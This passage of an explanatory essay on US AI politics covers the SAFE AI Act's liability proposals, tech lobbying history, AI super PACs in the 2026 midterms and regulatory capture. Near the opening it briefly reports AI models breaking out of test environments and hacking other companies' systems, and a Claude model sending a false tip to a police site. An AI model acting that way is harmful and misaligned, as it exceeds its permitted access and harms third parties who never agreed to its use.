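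The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act is the broadest of these bills. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19, 2026, and a discussion draft on December 2. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

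*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. CSIS points out that most software disputes depend on the license terms customers accept, and that these private contracts leave physical damage and negligence largely unaddressed. Third parties are a sensible group to start with, because someone whose system an AI agent breaks into may never have accepted any terms and had no chance to choose a safer product.

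Nobody at Anthropic meant the Claude model to send the false tip to a Philadelphia police site, and the police were not using the model. If the tip had named an innocent person, that person would seem to have the sort of claim the sponsors have in mind. The dentist's position is less clear, because a court might not consider a chatbot's answer to a patient's question an "action" against the dentist. If it did, the clause would cover much ordinary chatbot output, and Cato's worry about speech would carry more weight.

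It also matters a great deal whether a developer could escape liability by showing that it had been careful. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm regardless. In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) says the idea is gaining support but might not work and could hold back open-source AI. Kahn also warns that it might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. A developer that gives its model away cannot supervise what strangers do with it and may earn nothing to pay damages with. This concern is close to Wyden's about small websites, and it is a better reason to limit what small developers owe than to excuse the largest companies.

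Carson would instead let agencies set liability standards by category of risk, so the rules could change without a new act of Congress. Carson would also require developers to carry insurance. Insurers would charge more for riskier systems and adjust their prices as claims came in. Congress would then not have to predict what AI will do in ten years, although insurers would have little experience on which to base their first prices.

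## Technology lobbying, from the dot-com firms to the AI companies

Until the late 1990s, Microsoft had one Washington lobbyist, who worked out of a sales office in the Maryland suburbs. O'Mara described this in August 2024 on the podcast she recorded with Tristan Harris and Brody Mullins, a journalist who has written a history of lobbying. Best of the Left's *A Pivotal Moment for Big Tech, Both Old and New* (2024), a compilation of podcast clips, includes long excerpts from the conversation.

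### How the industry learned to lobby

Mullins began his account in the 1970s. Before then, he said, companies had very little influence in Washington, and even General Motors lost a fight over car safety to one consumer advocate, Ralph Nader. Then inflation and oil prices cut into profits, executives blamed federal rules, and companies started hiring lobbyists and giving money to campaigns. Harris, citing Mullins's book, said the number of registered lobbyists rose from five or six dozen in 1967 to nearly 15,000 in 2007. Some of that increase came from a 1995 law that required many more lobbyists to register.

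O'Mara added that big business was unpopular at the start of the 1970s, so companies worked on their public image as well as lobbying on particular bills. Computer companies benefited from the same mood because they did not look like old industry. Both parties already supported them, and she said they hardly needed organized lobbying at first "because lawmakers loved them."

O'Mara dates the change to the government's antitrust suit against Microsoft. Bill Gates had joked that the worst thing that could happen to him in Washington was a fatal fall on the steps of the Federal Trade Commission. In 2000 a judge ordered the company to be broken up. An appeals court reversed that order a year later, but Microsoft had learned that regulators could threaten its business, and it built one of the largest lobbying operations in the capital. Silicon Valley companies, which had cheered the lawsuit, later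 drew the same lesson.

If O'Mara is right, technology companies began lobbying in Washington mainly out of fear. That complicates her praise of antitrust enforcement, because a lawsuit that restrains one company can also prompt a whole industry to lobby.

Mullins said that companies now lobby by running something like a presidential campaign for or against a policy, with pollsters, organizers and television advertising. In 2012 technology companies fought two bills against online piracy with the slogan that the bills would kill the internet, which Mullins called untrue but very effective. He said that several antitrust bills died in the Senate partly because technology companies ran advertisements in key states and senators feared that the next ones would target them. This may help explain why Congress never passed the most important of the five House bills that O'Mara had praised in 2021.

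Mullins greatly overstated AT&T's lobbying budget when he put it at $100 million in 2006 and 2007. Center for Humane Technology could not verify that figure and published a correction with the company's actual lobbying spending, which was $27.4 million in 2006 and $16.5 million in 2007. The claim that technology is now the second-biggest lobbying power in Washington, and was not ten years earlier, comes from the program's summary. O'Mara said only that the biggest spenders on lobbying are also the most profitable industries: "pharma, oil and gas, and now tech."

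### Whether AI favors the incumbents

Five months before the podcast, Project Syndicate published O'Mara's essay "Big Tech, But Bigger". It begins with a November 1991 special issue of *Time* on California's faltering economy, political strife and natural disasters. The commercial internet ended that slump, and O'Mara thinks the AI boom looks a lot like the recovery. But she expects AI to strengthen incumbent companies, whereas the internet disrupted them.

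This difference matters for lobbying, although O'Mara does not draw that inference herself. In 1996, most of the companies that would get rich from the internet either did not exist or had no lobbyists. The experienced lobbyists worked for telephone companies, which were busy fighting one another. If AI favors incumbents, the companies with the most to gain from AI law already had large Washington offices before ChatGPT came out. Lawmakers who hold back from regulating can also no longer tell themselves that they are helping the underdog, a belief that O'Mara gives as one reason for the restraint of the 1990s.

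The filmmaker and former software entrepreneur Charles Ferguson took the opposite view in the same outlet a year later. He argued in *How AI Will Disrupt Big Tech* (Ferguson, 2025) that AI was already undermining the core businesses of Google, Microsoft and Apple.

The rise of OpenAI and Anthropic is good evidence for Ferguson's argument. Each is now worth close to $1 trillion, according to *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a critical study by Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter rules on political money. Some incumbents have also begun to act as if they feel threatened. Battelle Media's *The Rhymes of Tech History* (2026) describes Microsoft warning its customers away from the most advanced models, and Apple closing its app store to AI startups and suing OpenAI.

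But O'Mara's thesis can hold even if some newcomers succeed. OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on the incumbents' money and computing power to grow. By the end of 2024, Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic. According to AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, computing matters even more than the investments because developers keep building larger models, which need more computing power, and they rent much of it from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Those three can therefore earn money from AI even when another company's model wins, and they can afford years of losses on their own models.

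The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, quoted in Fortune (2025), acknowledged that large-scale computing often requires a long contract that most academics and many startups cannot afford. Albergotti, a technology journalist at Semafor, considers it an indictment of American innovation that some early web companies are building AI infrastructure, and partly blames cuts in federal research money after the Cold War.

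O'Mara was right about the incumbents' strength, but two newcomers have joined them at the top. The newcomers took up politics much faster than Microsoft did. Microsoft was more than twenty years old when the Justice Department sued it, whereas Anthropic, founded in 2021, spent $1.56 million on lobbying in the first three months of 2026.

### What the companies spend on lobbyists

Lobbying here means paying people to influence officials directly. Companies must report their lobbying spending to Congress every quarter. These reports generally leave out advertising aimed at the public, so they omit much of what Mullins described, and they do not cover spending on elections.

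OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent a combined $50.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025. The total comes from Issue One, a nonprofit that studies money in politics, and appears in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR report from June 2026. It covers more than AI policy, because Meta and Alphabet also lobby on antitrust, privacy and children's safety.

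The figures for the third quarter of 2026 cover a different group, so they cannot be added to the 2025 total. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an investigation by the Project On Government Oversight, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying that quarter, 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

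The spending is growing fast but is still modest. Even on the corrected figure and without adjusting for inflation, AT&T alone spent more on lobbying in 2006 than these three companies together spent in the first nine months of 2026. Their money did much more to change the politics of AI, for better or worse, when they spent it on elections.

### The super PACs and Alex Bores

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Two networks of super PACs have done most of the campaigning over AI.

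Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm invests in OpenAI, gave it $25 million each. *The AI Factions*, a guide to AI politics (Gage, 2026), reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave $25 million together.

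Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose it. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit, Public First Action. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic has barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network. This restriction probably matters less than it seems to, because a gift that pays for a group's other work frees more of its remaining money for campaigns.

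The networks opposed each other in a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assembly member who had once worked at the data company Palantir, entered the race for New York's 12th Congressional District in October 2025. He had co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner would almost certainly go to Congress.

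Leading the Future opposed Bores, and an early advertisement from its side warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future ultimately spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, about 42% of what the two networks spent on that year's primaries.

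Bores lost on June 23, finishing second to Micah Lasher, another assembly member. Leading the Future had defeated its target, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so it is hard to see what the money achieved for AI policy. Public First lost despite outspending its rival by almost two to one. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's investigation, quotes Bores as saying that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

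Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks the industry's political spending, told Michigan Public before the vote that one junior member of Congress would hardly affect AI law. She thought the super PACs mostly wanted to warn other candidates that supporting strict rules might bring millions of dollars in spending against them. Mullins's senators had similarly feared the next round of advertisements.

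If that was the plan, it did not work well in public. Candidates attacked the industry throughout the autumn, and Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost. Stan reports that Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

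Estimates of the total depend on what people count. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to White's tracker, which Stan cites. Gage, using a different tracker, gives $72.3 million as of November 6. The Campaign Legal Center reports more than $180 million because it counts what AI companies, executives and investors gave, including gifts to "dark money" groups that do not disclose their donors. White's often-repeated figure of $250 million includes the cryptocurrency industry, which spent far more than the AI industry did.

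Voters may also struggle to find out who was paid. Bot Mutiny reports that Sledge found Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

### A backlash at the polls

Some campaigners think the election began a new politics in which AI money hurts candidates more than it helps them. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which campaigns ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account. One in North Carolina attacked the Republican Laurie Buckhout simply for having an AI super PAC's support. From 2020 to 2024, Democrats and their allies had run only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech. Campaigns test their messages before paying to broadcast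 them, so the number of races is a fairly good sign that the message appealed to voters.

Tech Oversight campaigns for stricter rules, so it has an incentive to credit the issue with Democratic victories. Democrats did win control of Congress, and voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, though those votes may have been about electricity bills or noise. In *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, written for the Center for AI Safety, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) call AI's effect on the congressional results unclear, even though the center also favors regulation. They cite a poll in which 56% of voters gave AI and data centers substantial weight when choosing a candidate, but more named corruption and the cost of living.

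The super PACs' record also needs careful interpretation. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that industry groups spread small sums among candidates who are certain to win, which rewards friends and improves the groups' success rate. Their failures in close races are more informative, but most of the money in those races came from crypto, and many of the Republicans they backed would have lost anyway in a good year for Democrats.

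On the podcast, O'Mara said that breaking up the concentrated wealth and power of the early twentieth century took government action, citizens organizing their own lobbies, and voters choosing lawmakers who favored regulation. Mullins, answering the same question, said that Americans had the votes but were too disorganized to use them. By 2026 they were better organized, although an AI company and its chief executive had paid for some of the organizing.

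### AI companies that ask for rules

According to Gage's figures, committees that favored AI safeguards spent $44.4 million on elections, while committees on Leading the Future's side spent $27.9 million. This spending is the main difficulty with seeing AI lobbying as the industry against the public. It is also inconsistent with what Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, told POGO, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

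O'Mara warned on the podcast against treating the industry as a single bloc. In the 1980s, American chipmakers wanted protection from Japanese competition, while computer makers wanted cheap Japanese chips. The chipmakers got much of what they wanted in a 1986 trade agreement, and computer makers paid more for memory. Such a split can give lawmakers more than one expert opinion, but neither is necessarily good for everyone else.

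Critics suspect that companies asking for regulation are seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. Harris described a Senate forum at which every technology executive raised a hand to support federal regulation of AI. The next day, he said, their policy teams began working against particular regulations. Mullins thought Facebook could safely invite Congress to regulate it because it knew Congress was too dysfunctional to do so.

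O'Mara said this was not the first time an industry had asked for regulation. She gave no example, but AT&T is a good one. Its president, Theodore Vail, accepted public regulation in the early twentieth century, and the company continued to dominate the telephone business until 1984.

Leading the Future's backers and the Campaign Legal Center both allege regulatory capture. The backers say that regulation entrenches incumbents, and a trillion-dollar company can indeed afford compliance lawyers more easily than a startup can. The Campaign Legal Center accuses the whole industry, including Anthropic, and argues that companies tend to get the policies they pay for.

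California's AI safety bill of 2024, SB 1047, is a useful test of the first version. It would have required safety plans, outside audits and whistleblower protection, but only for models that cost at least $100 million to train, or for expensive modifications of them, so small startups would have had nothing to comply with. In an interview included in the same Best of the Left compilation, Nathan Calvin, who helped draft the bill, said that Anthropic stayed neutral and offered support if legislators made certain changes. Andreessen's firm and Google were among the bill's opponents. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

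The threshold makes it hard to believe that the bill was a plot against small companies, but Anthropic may still have acted out of self-interest. The interviewer had the impression that nearly all the large AI companies already followed some version of these policies. A law that requires what a company already does adds little burden for that company and prevents less careful rivals from skipping such measures. That would help Anthropic, but it would also be the purpose of the law. It is sensible to judge such a request by what the rule would do, and in particular by whether it would bind the company that wants it.

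Leading the Future's request looks worse on that test. A national rulebook could be strict, but the group also wants light regulation, so it presumably doesn't want a strict one. So far it has not got its way in Congress. The moratorium on state AI laws failed before the super PAC existed, and the leading federal bills would now leave stronger state laws alone. The Campaign Legal Center has better evidence of influence in the White House. AI companies gave generously to Trump's inauguration, and he later ordered a legal challenge to state AI laws, though he may already have agreed with the companies.

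The donors' positions are also less fixed than the division into two camps suggests. Brockman helped pay for Leading the Future and then, in November 2026, joined Altman in calling for agreed limits on how capable AI may become. These two actions would be compatible if Brockman objected to state laws but not to limits as such, or if the companies preferred to write the limits themselves.

Officials would need their own technical knowledge to tell the difference, and O'Mara thinks they have lost much of it. She described agencies like the FTC as working "on a shoestring", while for fifteen years industry salaries had drawn experts out of universities and government. She wants the public sector to rebuild its ability to understand technology and regulate it well, even where that cuts into profits. Stricter limits on political spending alone would not give officials that ability, and without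 it they have to rely on engineers at one AI company, such as Anthropic, to check the claims of another, such as OpenAI.
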